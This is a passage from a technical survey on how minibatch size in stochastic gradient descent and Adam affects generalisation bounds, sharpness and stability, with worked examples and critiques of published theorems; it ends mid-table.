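For a smooth convex loss with G = 1, the shared-draws bound is 0.00004 in every row. The virtual-noise bound is far weaker here, but it doesn't require the loss to be convex or Lipschitz. It is also smaller for large batches, even under linear scaling. At the best s, it falls as (nb)^(−1/3) until the term β²d/2, which doesn't depend on b, dominates. Neu and colleagues find the same rates, which are n^(−1/3) for a constant batch size with steps of order 1/n, and n^(−1/2) for batches of order √n with steps of order 1/√n. Batches larger than √n don't improve the order further.

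These formulas assume a single pass. After the first pass, wₜ depends on the examples in the batch, and Vₜ no longer equals σ²/b. In a network that fits every training example perfectly, all the batch gradients are zero, so Vₜ is ‖∇F(wₜ)‖² for every batch size. Neu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of batch size over several passes is unclear.

The bound also grows with the number of parameters, d. With a million parameters and the other constants unchanged, the term containing β²d/2 alone gives a bound of 3.2, which is useless because the loss is at most 1. Local sensitivity along a real training path may be much lower than global smoothness allows, and noise shaped to the loss surface can reduce the dependence on d.

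The paper notes that larger batches improve its bound but tend to do worse in practice. A flatter final solution reduces the sensitivity term, so small batches could help indirectly if they lead to flatter solutions. The theorem takes the solution as given and doesn't show that small batches have this effect.

### Attempts to improve the virtual noise

In the construction of Neu and colleagues, the virtual noise and the sensitivity term both build up over training. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead add fresh virtual noise to the current SGD parameters at each step and discard the earlier noise (*Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*). For bounded losses, they state a path term of order 1/n, compared with (nb)^(−1/2) in the earlier analysis. With the best noise level, their total bound is of order n^(−2/3), which does not depend on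 b.

The 1/n has the same form as the average shift of 2ηG/n in the SGLD calculation, but that calculation is valid only if the noise accumulates. Suppose a changed example shifts the parameters by the same amount a at each of T steps. Accumulated noise has variance Tρ², so the divergence is (Ta)²/(2Tρ²) = Ta²/(2ρ²), the sum of the single-step divergences. If the noise is fresh at each step instead, its variance at the end is only ρ², and the divergence is T times as large, T²a²/(2ρ²). The theorem of Xiong and colleagues nevertheless adds up only one-step contributions.

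The coin-flip example from the convex case shows the theorem can't hold as stated. Let the loss be wz, cut off at −1 and 1 to keep it bounded, and take 1,000 steps of size 0.0001. The parameter never comes near the cut-off, so the expected gap is exactly 0.1/n for every batch size. With virtual noise of standard deviation 1/3, the theorem's path term is at most 0.0134/n and the sensitivity term is about 0.0003/n, so their sum is at most about a seventh of the true gap. This counterexample isn't a published result. It doesn't rule out a path term of order 1/n, but such a term would have to grow faster with the number of steps than the theorem's does.

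The paper's bound for clipped SGD, which shortens any batch gradient longer than a threshold, instead favours small batches. For bounded losses, its path term is proportional to b/n, so it grows with batch size when the number of steps is fixed. The proof allows one changed example to alter the whole clipped gradient, so the bound lacks the factor 1/b that would reflect that example's weight in the batch.

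Neu and colleagues have to fix the noise schedule in advance, although the best noise level may change as training moves between flat and sharp regions. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) keeps the accumulated noise but lets its covariance at each step depend on past parameters, batches and gradients, but not on the current batch.

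This flexibility has a price, because past gradients depend on the training data and the comparison distribution may not. If the actual noise has variance ρ² and the comparison noise has variance r², each parameter adds

½(ρ²/r² − 1 − log(ρ²/r²))

to the divergence at each step. For a ratio of 2 that is 0.153. With a thousand parameters and a thousand steps the total is about 153,000, which for n = 50,000 already pushes the bound above 1. The extra cost disappears if the comparison can reproduce the covariance without access to the data, for example from a fixed rule or from the noisy path itself. The batch gradient's deviation from ∇F is still in the numerator, so adaptive noise doesn't by itself turn gradient noise into an advantage.

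### SGD as a diffusion near a minimum

He, Liu and Tao (2019), in *Control Batch Size and Learning Rate to Generalize Well*, treat gradient noise as useful randomness. They assume that the noise is Gaussian and that SGD has settled into random motion around one minimum.

In one dimension, let the training loss be λw²/2 and let c be the variance of a single example's gradient. Each update is

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ + η · noise, where the noise has variance c/b.

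Once the spread of w stops changing, its variance v satisfies v = (1 − ηλ)²v + η²c/b, and so

v = ηc/(bλ(2 − ηλ)) ≈ ηc/(2bλ) for small ηλ.

The noise scale η/b therefore sets the width of the distribution. With many parameters, the continuous version of this motion is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Its final distribution is a Gaussian whose covariance Σ satisfies

AΣ + ΣA = (η/b)C,

where A is the Hessian and C is the covariance of a single example's gradient.

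The next step is a PAC-Bayes bound, which compares the distribution Q of trained models with a prior P chosen before seeing the data. In McAllester's version for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − p over the training set, the expected loss averaged over Q exceeds the training loss averaged over Q by at most

√((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/p) + log n + 2)/(2n − 1)).

He and colleagues choose a prior with mean zero and variance 1 for each parameter, and place the minimum at zero. If A and C commute, then Σ = (η/(2b))CA⁻¹, and the Gaussian formula gives

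KL(Q‖P) = ½[(η/(2b)) · tr(CA⁻¹) + d · log(2b/η) − log det(CA⁻¹) − d].

He and Tao (2022), in *Super-model ecosystem*, write out the main steps of this proof. As b/η grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The second wins as long as

d > (η/(2b)) · tr(CA⁻¹).

The paper's main conclusion, that the bound rises with the ratio of batch size to learning rate (b/η), assumes this condition. A smaller batch spreads the trained models more widely, which brings their distribution closer to the broad prior.

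He et al. justify the condition by the large number of parameters in modern networks. But tr(CA⁻¹) is also a sum over all parameters, so having many of them isn't enough to satisfy the condition. The right-hand side is the total variance of the trained parameters, so the condition requires their average variance to be below 1, the variance of the prior.

The bound also omits the increase in average training loss that the scatter causes. Taking the trace of the equation for Σ gives this increase as (η/(4b)) · tr(C). The table includes it for d = 1,000, n = 50,000, p = 0.05 and η = 0.1, with a curvature of 0.0001 and a gradient variance of 0.1 for each parameter.

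| Batch size | Variance per parameter | KL divergence | PAC-Bayes term | Added training loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3,349 | 0.183 | 0.5 | 0.683 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.05 | 0.063 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 701 | 0.085 | 0.005 | 0.090 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 1,808 | 0.135 | 0.0005 | 0.136 |

The PAC-Bayes term rises with b only above b = 50.

### Testing the assumptions

The divergence of zero in the table means that the trained models have the same distribution as the prior, so they have learnt nothing from the data. This can happen only because He and colleagues moved the minimum to the centre of the prior. The location of the minimum depends on the data, but the prior can't, so the divergence needs an extra term equal to half the squared distance between the minimum and the prior's centre. *Positive-Negative Momentum* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) includes this term, as does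 *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), which applies the diffusion model to training on human feedback. If the batch size doesn't change which minimum SGD finds, the extra term is the same for every b, so the bound is larger but still rises with b/η.

He and Tao avoid the problem in fine-tuning by using the distribution of pre-trained models as the prior, which they can do because it doesn't depend on the new data. Their divergence term includes the squared shift of the minimum divided by the variance after pre-training. A small pre-training batch increases that variance, so the same shift adds less to the divergence.

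Constant gradient noise is a doubtful assumption for networks that fit their training data. If every example has zero loss at the minimum, every example's gradient there is zero, so C = 0. The distribution of trained models then collapses to a point and the bound is infinite. This problem is relevant to the paper's own experiments, whose networks had a training error close to zero. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) lets the noise vary with the parameters. The final distribution is then a power law instead of a Gaussian, but the bound's prior is again centred on the minimum.

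The theorem is most favourable for small batches, where the Gaussian assumption is weakest. The central limit theorem supports that assumption when the gradient is averaged over a large batch, but not when it comes from a single example. The formula also requires A⁻¹, which doesn't exist if the loss is completely flat in some direction, as it often is in networks with more parameters than examples.

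Training may also stop long before the distribution settles. In the table's example, the effect of SGD's starting point takes about 1/(ηλ) = 100,000 steps to fade. That is 100 epochs for b = 50 but 10,000 epochs for b = 5,000. He et al. trained for 200 epochs, which would be 2,000 steps at the larger batch size.

The paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2019) raised some of these points. One doubted that the gradients are Gaussian, noted that a batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of ∇F only if training hasn't already used those examples, and found the bound very similar to London's. Another wanted a wider range of models and data, and warned that a smaller gap doesn't guarantee a better test result. A third praised the theory and the experiments. According to the meta-review, opinions were mixed and some assumptions needed more justification.

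Xie and colleagues dispute the practical advice to keep increasing η/b. Very small batches are slow, very large steps can make training diverge, and η/b usually has to be reduced towards the end for training to converge. Their own bound uses a prior of variance 1/κ, where κ is the strength of the weight decay. They assume that the gradient noise has covariance A/b, which gives each trained parameter a variance of η/(2b). They conclude that more noise improves the bound while η/(2bκ) < 1, but their prior leads to the condition ηκ/(2b) < 1. For their typical values of η = 0.001, b = 128 and κ = 0.0001, ηκ/(2b) is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The noise variance could therefore grow more than two billion times before the bound stopped improving, which is possible only because the bound on the gap ignores the damage to the training loss.

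### A case where the gap can be calculated

The bound of He and colleagues is lower for small batches at a fixed step size, as long as the trained models are less spread out than the prior, and it doesn't change when the step size is scaled linearly with the batch size. The bound of Neu and colleagues is lower for large batches, as is the SGLD bound at a fixed step size. He and colleagues treat gradient noise as randomness that hides the data, while Neu and colleagues treat it as information about the data and add Gaussian noise to hide it.

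A simple problem shows how little the direction of either bound may say about the gap itself. Let each example be a number z with mean zero and variance 1, and let the loss be λ(w − z)²/2. The training loss is then exactly quadratic and the gradient noise has constant variance, as in the diffusion model, although the loss is unbounded. After long training, w fluctuates around the sample mean z̄. The expected gap is λE[wz̄], and since the fluctuations average to zero, it equals

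λE[z̄²] = λ/n,

whatever the batch size or step size, provided that SGD is stable. The fluctuations raise the training loss and the expected loss by the same amount, about ηλ²/(4b) for large n and small ηλ. In this problem, the noise of small batches doesn't affect the gap and makes the model slightly worse.

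## How gradient noise selects among solutions

The quadratic example has only one minimum, so gradient noise only moves the parameters around it. A large network has many sets of parameters with training loss close to zero, and these can perform very differently on new data. Noise may affect which of them training reaches.

### When SGD leaves a minimum

Suppose a model with one parameter w fits every training example exactly at w = 0, and the loss on example i is hᵢw²/2. The curvatures hᵢ have mean a and variance s² over the training set. A step on a batch with average curvature h multiplies w by 1 − ηh. With sampling with replacement, h has mean a and variance s²/b, so

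E[wₜ₊₁²] = ((1 − ηa)² + η²s²/b) · E[wₜ²].

The mean squared distance from the minimum stays bounded only if this factor is at most 1, which means

η(a² + s²/b) ≤ 2a.

Suppose one example in ten has curvature 10 and the others have curvature 0, so that a = 1 and s = 3. The largest stable step size is then 0.2 for b = 1 and 1 for b = 9, and it approaches 2 for very large batches. With η = 0.5 and b = 1, nine steps in ten leave w unchanged and the tenth multiplies it by −4, so the mean squared distance from the minimum grows by a factor of 2.5 per step. With b = 9, that distance halves at every step. At the same step size, training can therefore stay near some minima with large batches that it would leave with small ones.

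If the step size instead grows linearly with the batch, as η = 0.1b, the condition becomes 0.1b + 0.9 ≤ 2, so SGD can stay at this minimum only for b up to 11. Linear scaling keeps the noise term ηs²/b constant, but ηa² grows with b.

Under this condition, a flatter minimum can be less stable than a sharper one. With s = 3 and b = 9, the largest step size allowed is 1 for a minimum with a = 1, but about 0.2 for one with a = 0.1. The second minimum is flatter on average but less stable because a few examples have far more curvature than the rest. Small batches favour flatness only if s and a increase together. If s = 3a, for example, the condition becomes a ≤ 2/(η(1 + 9/b)), which limits sharpness to 0.2/η for b = 1 and to 1/η for b = 9.

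### Networks with many parameters

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, extend this argument to many parameters. They measure the spread of curvature by non-uniformity, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of mean(Hᵢ²) − H², where Hᵢ is the Hessian for example i and H is the average Hessian. For batches much smaller than the data set, their simplified conditions limit sharpness to 2/η and non-uniformity to √b/η, so batch size affects only the limit on non-uniformity.

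A loss on two examples, with minima at x = 0 and x = 1, illustrates the difference. The minima are equally sharp, with an average curvature of 2 at each. At x = 0 both examples have curvature 2, while at x = 1 the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. (The paper prints half these values, but its spread of 1.8 matches the ones given here.) With a step size of 0.7, full-batch descent stays at whichever minimum it starts near, while SGD with b = 1 leaves x = 1 and settles at x = 0.

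Wu and colleagues also trained small networks on about 1,000 images. On two classes of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01, non-uniformity was about 350 after full-batch training and about 100 with b = 4, below the predicted limit of 200 for that batch size. Smaller batches also gave lower sharpness. The theory doesn't directly explain this, but it probably happened because sharpness was roughly proportional to non-uniformity across the trained networks, as in the case s = 3a.

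In another experiment, SGD started from a solution that full-batch descent had found on clothing images, some with random labels. The solution's non-uniformity was 51.7. At a step size of 0.1, the limit on non-uniformity is 20 for b = 4 and 100 for b = 100, and SGD left the solution when b = 4 but stayed when b = 100. The gain in accuracy from leaving could be small. On the clean images, test accuracy rose from 80.04% to 80.73% with b = 1, and full-batch descent with a step size of 0.3 also left the solution and reached 80.26%.

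Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023) derive an exact stability threshold for models with many parameters in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*. They prove that the largest stable step size never falls as b grows. This step size is the same as for a method that takes a single-example step with probability p = (n − b)/(b(n − 1)), which is about 1/b, and a full-batch step otherwise. They infer that even moderate batches are almost as stable as full-batch descent. The batch size needed for this depends on the spread of curvature. In the example with a = 1 and s = 3, a batch of 81 is needed to come within 10% of the full-batch limit.

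Small batches also limit the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove for squared loss and b = 1 that the trace at a stable zero-loss minimum is at most 2/η. Full-batch descent limits only the largest eigenvalue to 2/η, so the trace can be larger by a factor of up to the number of parameters. A necessary condition of Mulayoff and Michaeli extends the result to other batch sizes, although neither paper takes this step:

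Tr(H) ≤ 2/(ηp) ≈ 2b/η.

This limit depends on the noise scale η/b, so linear scaling leaves it unchanged.

All these conditions concern the mean squared distance. *Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) objects that such work assumes training is unstable whenever the variance diverges. Suppose η = 1, and half the examples have curvature 0.9 and half have curvature 3. Each step with b = 1 multiplies the distance by 0.1 or −2. The mean squared distance doubles at every step, but the distance in a typical run shrinks by a factor of five every two steps. The mean-square condition may still matter in a network, where one rare excursion can move the parameters permanently into another valley.

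The analysis also applies only to minima with some curvature. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has almost no curvature once the network fits every label with high confidence, so Wu and colleagues used squared loss in their experiments.

### The edge of stochastic stability

The stability condition gives only an upper limit on sharpness, but full-batch training usually comes close to it. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there while the loss continues to fall, a regime known as the edge of stability. With small batches, sharpness levels off below 2/η, at a value that nobody could predict for several years.

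Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does reach 2/η. For a random batch B with gradient g and Hessian H_B, they define

batch sharpness = E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²].

Batch sharpness is the curvature of a batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient g, averaged over batches with more weight on those with larger gradients. A step of −ηg changes the loss on that batch by about −η‖g‖² + η²gᵀH_B g/2. So when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η, a step on average raises the loss on the batch used to compute it.

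In their main example, a fully connected network trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for every batch size and step size shown. Ordinary sharpness settled below that level, and smaller batches gave lower values. In the one-parameter example, ordinary sharpness is 1 for every b, but batch sharpness is E[h³]/E[h²], which is 10 for b = 1 and 2.4 for b = 9. If training stops sharpening when batch sharpness reaches 2/η, ordinary sharpness will be 0.2/η for b = 1 and about 0.8/η for b = 9.

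However, batch sharpness doesn't give the exact stability limit. With b = 9 and η = 0.9 in the same example, batch sharpness exceeds 2/η, yet the mean squared distance shrinks by 18% per step. This unpublished counterexample means that crossing 2/η guarantees divergence on a quadratic loss only under further conditions. The original claim omits these conditions, and a follow-up paper repeats it.

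Momentum replaces the gradient g in each update with a running sum, v ← μv + g, where μ is between 0 and 1. In full-batch descent, this raises the limit on sharpness from 2/η to 2(1 + μ)/η, where η is the learning rate. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum has the opposite effect with small batches, where batch sharpness levelled off near 2(1 − μ)/η. For η = 0.005 and μ = 0.9, the full-batch limit is 760 and the small-batch level is about 40, compared with 400 without momentum.

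Their formula for one parameter covers both cases:

1/η_max = a/(2(1 + μ)) + s²/(2ab(1 − μ)).

Setting μ = 0 gives the condition derived above. For a = 1 and s = 3, the values are:

| Batch size | Batch sharpness | Largest step size | Largest step size with μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 81 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Very large | 1 | 2 | 3.8 |

When noise dominates, momentum raises the effective step size from η to η/(1 − μ), which is ten times as large here. When there is little noise, successive gradients across a steep valley point in opposite directions and partly cancel in momentum's running sum.

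Andreyev and colleagues also changed the batch size in the middle of a run. This immediately changes batch sharpness but not ordinary sharpness. When they cut the batch size, the loss spiked and batch sharpness then returned to its earlier level. When they increased it, sharpness began to rise again. The experiments used squared loss and image classifiers no larger than an 18-layer network, because calculating the curvature of individual examples takes too much compute for large models.

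### From flatness to generalisation

The flat-minima hypothesis, which Keskar and colleagues' large-batch experiments popularised, holds that small batches lead to flatter minima and that flatter minima generalise better. The results above support the first claim when the step size stays the same. Theorists have proved the second only for restricted networks or special data.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use the fact that the first layer of a network multiplies its weights by the input. A small change in the input therefore has the same effect as a small change in those weights. At a flat minimum the output barely responds to changes in the weights, so it also varies slowly around the training inputs. If almost every new input lies within a distance δ of a training input, the predictions on new inputs can't be far wrong. With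 mean-square stability, the leading term of their bound on the expected squared error is proportional to

δ² · √(ndb)/η,

where d is the number of parameters. At a fixed step size it grows like √b, and under linear scaling it falls like 1/√b. With n = 50,000 and a million parameters, √(nd) is about 220,000, so the bound is useful only if the training inputs cover the distribution very densely.

Wu and Su avoid this dependence on the number of parameters for two-layer ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected loss at a stable zero-loss minimum is at most of order 1/(η²n) for SGD with b = 1 and D/(η²n) for full-batch descent. Their proof bounds the loss by the squared trace divided by n. Inserting the limit of 2b/η from above gives, as an unpublished extension,

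min(b², D)/(η²n).

At a fixed step size, this bound rises with the batch size until b = √D. Under linear scaling, it stays constant up to that point and then falls. The theorem applies only with at least about D² training examples. For CIFAR-10, where each image has D = 3,072 numbers, that would be more than nine million.

The advantage of noise is clearer in diagonal linear networks, which compute Σ uⱼvⱼxⱼ and so represent only linear functions. With suitably scaled inputs, the trace is about Σ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²), which is at least 2Σ|uⱼvⱼ|. Stability with b = 1 therefore limits the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is enough to learn a sparse function from few examples, whereas full-batch stability limits only the largest coefficient. Wu and Su tested this with 300 examples and 1,000 coefficients, of which three were nonzero in the true function. As the step size grew, test error fell clearly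 for SGD but hardly at all for full-batch descent.

The best-known objection to the hypothesis is that sharpness depends on how a network represents a function, as Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017. The two-weight network from the start, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², has a minimum wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and its sharpness there is w₁² + w₂². The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), yet the network computes the same function at both points. With a step size of 0.1, neither SGD nor full-batch descent can stay at the second point, but this rules out only one of the sets of weights that compute the function.

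One reply is that flatness may be sufficient for good generalisation without being necessary. Since w₁² + w₂² is at least 2|w₁w₂|, low sharpness guarantees a small slope, but high sharpness can accompany a small or a large slope. Ma and Ying defend flatness in this way, as do Wu and Su.

Another reply is that training rarely produces such lopsided weights. With small steps, the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring ReLU layers hardly changes, so layers that start out balanced stay balanced. In a network that Ma and Ying trained, the norm of the first layer rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in 20,000 steps and then stayed almost constant. In Wu and Su's diagonal networks, SGD even balanced layers that started out very unequal.

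Other researchers have proposed sharpness measures that don't change under rescaling. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, consider the evidence for these measures mixed, citing a 2023 comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues. They also cite a 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues of many generalisation measures, in which gradient variance predicted generalisation. Such correlations are hard to interpret when runs differ in step size or batch size, since either setting can change sharpness and test error through separate mechanisms.

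### Gradient variance instead of flatness

SGD may favour solutions where gradients vary little across training examples, whether or not those solutions are flat. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, built two-dimensional training losses by averaging 30 functions drawn with replacement from a set of 30. In the case they show, the loss had a spurious minimum that was deeper and wider than the one that generalised better. SGD still moved to the better minimum, where the gradients of the individual functions varied less. Over 100 starting points, its average test loss was 5.33, compared with about 11 for full-batch descent with added Gaussian noise and about 14 without it. Since adding Gaussian noise did not match SGD's result, the advantage came from noise that depends on the data.

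They connect gradient variance to generalisation through algorithmic stability. Let Δ be the change in the final parameters when one training example changes. If the full gradient is close to zero at the end of training, a second-order expansion gives

expected gap ≈ (n/2) · E[ΔᵀHΔ].

The printed lemma lacks the factor n, which is necessary because exactly minimising the quadratic loss at the end of the last section gives E[Δ²] = 2/n² and a gap of λ/n. In the formula, curvature matters only in the directions the solution moves when the data change. The rescaling objection doesn't apply to the formula either, because multiplying a weight by ten multiplies its component of Δ by ten and divides its curvature by a hundred.

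Batch size enters through a result of Smith and colleagues from 2021. For small step sizes, SGD behaves on average as if the training loss included a penalty proportional to

(n − b)/(n − 1) · Γ/b,

where Γ is the average squared distance between an example's gradient and the full gradient. A smaller batch means a stronger penalty. Lan and colleagues argue that lower variance along the training path makes Δ smaller, but their bound on Δ has a second term that this penalty doesn't control. Since Γ is zero at every solution that fits all the examples exactly, the penalty can influence the path to such solutions but can't rank them once training has arrived.

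### Adam: large batches that fit noise

These results are for SGD, but most large models are now trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves, for artificial data, that batch size has a much larger effect with these optimisers.

Each example has a label y of −1 or +1 and two patches, in random order. The signal patch is yv, where v is a fixed vector with a single nonzero entry. The noise patch is −αyv, a weak copy of the signal with the wrong sign, plus Gaussian values at a few random positions that differ between examples. The model is a two-layer convolutional network that applies the same filters to both patches. It can fit the training data by learning v, which works for all examples, or by memorising the noise in each one.

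The theorems compare batches that contain a constant fraction of the data with much smaller ones. For Adam, the smaller batches must give at least on the order of log(1/ε) steps per epoch, where ε is the small constant in Adam's denominator. With suitable weight decay and a very small step size, large-batch Adam has, with high probability, a final test error close to ½ or higher, which is no better than random guessing, while the test error of small-batch Adam tends to zero as n grows. Both reach zero training error, so optimisation error can't explain the difference.

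This is because Adam divides each component of the gradient by its typical size, so a weight with a tiny but steady gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. In their proof, Tang and colleagues approximate Adam by a method that uses only the sign of each component and moves every weight by η.

Suppose training runs for 100 steps on 1,000 examples, and one weight responds only to the noise in one example. If that example's gradient for the weight is g, full-batch SGD moves the weight by ηg/1000 at each step, or 0.1ηg in total. With b = 10, the example appears in only one step and moves the weight by ηg/10, so the total is the same. With sign updates, full-batch training moves the weight by η at every step, or 100η in total, while training with b = 10 moves it by η once. Weights that respond to v move at every step with either batch size.

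Under full-batch training, many noise weights therefore grow together and soon fit the labels. The remaining gradient then comes mainly from the noise patches, which contain a reversed copy of the signal, so the network learns the wrong sign for v. With small batches, the network learns v first, and weight decay shrinks the noise weights during the long gaps between steps that include their examples. Adam can weaken this contrast because it keeps a running estimate of gradient size. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, that estimate spans about 1,000 steps, and the noise weight in this example would move by about 10η instead of η.

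AdamW applies weight decay separately from the normalised gradient. The theorems for AdamW show the same split between small and large batches, but they also require the small batch to be much smaller than √n, which is about 224 for n = 50,000. AdamW works with far stronger weight decay than Adam, which stays stuck at its starting point when the decay is too strong.

The data model requires extremely large patches. The number of noisy positions is of order √D/n², where D is the number of entries in a patch, so for there to be even one, D must be of order n⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ for n = 50,000. Tang and colleagues also trained two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that test error rose sharply once the batch size passed a threshold. But they note that some modern vision networks do well with large batches, contrary to the prediction, and suggest that architecture and normalisation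 layers may matter.

### Batch noise and Adam's memory

Batch size can also affect Adam through its memory of earlier gradients. Adam averages past gradients with decay rate β₁ and past squared gradients with decay rate β₂. Cattaneo and Shigida approximate Adam by a method without memory plus a correction, and average the correction over all orders of the data. To a first approximation, the correction acts like a penalty on ‖∇F_S‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. This sum is a rough measure of sharpness because it shows how much the training loss can rise when every weight changes slightly.

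Without batch noise, the coefficient of the penalty is

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂).

For the default values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the penalty's coefficient is 9 − 999 = −990. Because the coefficient is negative, the memory pushes training towards sharper regions. The coefficient is zero when β₁ = β₂.

Batch noise adds a term proportional to B/b, where b is the batch size and B, as in the gradient-diversity limit, is the total variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared length of the full gradient. This term can reverse the effect of β₂. With β₁ = 0.9, a larger β₂ favours flatter regions if b is well below 2B and sharper ones if b is well above it. Cattaneo and Shigida therefore recommend the default β₁ and β₂ for small batches and β₁ = β₂ for large ones.

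The prediction was tested by training a small language model on WikiText-2 until it overfitted. Larger values of β₂ mostly improved the best result on held-out text when batches were small, but worsened it when they were large. In a model with 280 million parameters that saw no text twice, the effect of β₂ on sharpness also changed direction with batch size.

The theory is meant to predict the direction of these effects, not their size. It keeps only the lowest-order noise terms and replaces the weights' separate noise levels with a single average. Cattaneo and Shigida acknowledge that its sharpness measure also changes under rescaling, but say that methods that reduce such measures still often improve generalisation.

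## Do computed bounds follow test error when the batch changes?

Depending on the theory, a bound may rise, fall or stay constant as the batch grows. Several groups have trained networks at different batch sizes and computed bounds, or the main quantities in them, for each network. Their results show whether the bounds at least move in the same direction as the measured error.

### Vacuous bounds

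A classifier's error rate cannot exceed 1 (100%), so an error bound above 1 is true of every classifier, trained or not. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, call such a bound vacuous. Many bounds for neural networks are vacuous by a wide margin. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) gives a value of 12,557.3 for a well-known bound based on the size of the weights, computed for a two-layer network trained on 4,000 pictures of cats and dogs.

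A vacuous bound can still rank batch sizes correctly. Suppose the true error is 2% for b = 32 and 3% for b = 512. Bounds of 2,000 and 3,000 would rank the two correctly, while bounds of 200,000 and 2,000 would not. Both pairs are valid, because a bound only limits the error from above. Bounds guarantee the right ranking only if the bound for one batch size is below the true error for the other, which here means a bound below 3% for b = 32. Few bounds for neural networks are that tight, and only an experiment can show whether the others rank batch sizes correctly.

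A non-vacuous bound may not follow test error any better when the batch size changes. Valle-Pérez and Louis think a good theory should capture the effect of batch size, but their non-vacuous bound doesn't. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, and that probability is the same for every batch size. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives bounds for unmodified ImageNet classifiers. The version that needs only training data had a correlation of 0.79 with test error, the same as training error had. Such a bound can't distinguish between batch sizes if every run stops at the same training error.

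### Noisy paths and large norms

The clearest mismatch between bounds and test error comes from Nagarajan and Kolter's *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained fully connected networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, using SGD with a step size of 0.1. Their main network had a depth of 5 and 1,024 units per layer. Training stopped when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly with a margin of at least 10, meaning that the right class scored at least 10 more than any other. With 16,384 training images, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude.

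Those bounds, due to Bartlett and colleagues and to Neyshabur and colleagues, have the form

(B·d·√h / (γ√n)) · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_d‖ · R,

up to constants and logarithms. B is the largest length of an input, d the depth, h the width and γ the margin. The spectral norm ‖W_k‖ is the most that layer k can stretch its input, and R measures how far the weights have moved from their initial values, relative to these norms.

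For inputs of length 10, the factor multiplying the product of the layers' spectral norms is 1.25 in this set-up. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product is 32 and the bound is 40R. If every norm is 5, the product is 3,125 and the bound is about 3,900R. Increasing each layer's norm 2.5-fold therefore raises the bound about 100-fold.

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that noisier updates may carry the weights further from their starting point. A rough calculation supports this. If the noise moved the weights in a random walk, they would be about ησ√(T/b) from their starting point after T steps. Making the batch a hundred times smaller would increase this distance tenfold for the same number of steps and a hundredfold for the same number of epochs. In real training, gradients also pull the weights back, so this isn't a prediction of the measured norms.

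The extra distance seems to have little effect on the predictions. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks on two different training sets from the same initial weights, and test error stayed the same along the straight line between the two solutions. This wide region counts as complexity in the bounds, although wide, flat regions are supposed to generalise well.

Batch size changed how the bounds responded to more data. With b = 1, they grew like n^0.68, so using four times as many images made them about 2.6 times as large. With b = 32, they fell like n^(−0.23), so the same increase in data reduced them by 27%. The test error fell by about 45% in both cases.

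Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds, which simultaneously limits the gap for every model that training might return. They prove that it can fail for a linear classifier whose inputs contain a signal and many noise coordinates. Training adds the noise of every example to the weights. This hardly affects predictions on new inputs, but the classifier would fail on a data set with the training set's signals and the opposite noise, and a uniform convergence bound must also cover such data sets. The final weights in this example are the same for every batch size, so the example explains why a bound can be vacuous for a good model, but not why the bounds on MNIST rose as the batch shrank.

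### Ranking tests

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on a much larger set of networks. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with three choices for each of seven settings, including batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. If it had stopped after a fixed number of epochs, some runs would have fitted the data better than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

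Their test compares networks that differ only in batch size. A pair counts as +1 if the measure and the generalisation gap put the two networks in the same order, and as −1 if they don't. The score is the average over all such pairs, so if there are no ties, a score of s means that a fraction (1 + s)/2 of the pairs is in the right order. Constants in a bound don't affect this test.

| Measure | Score for batch size | Pairs in the right order |
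|---|---|---|
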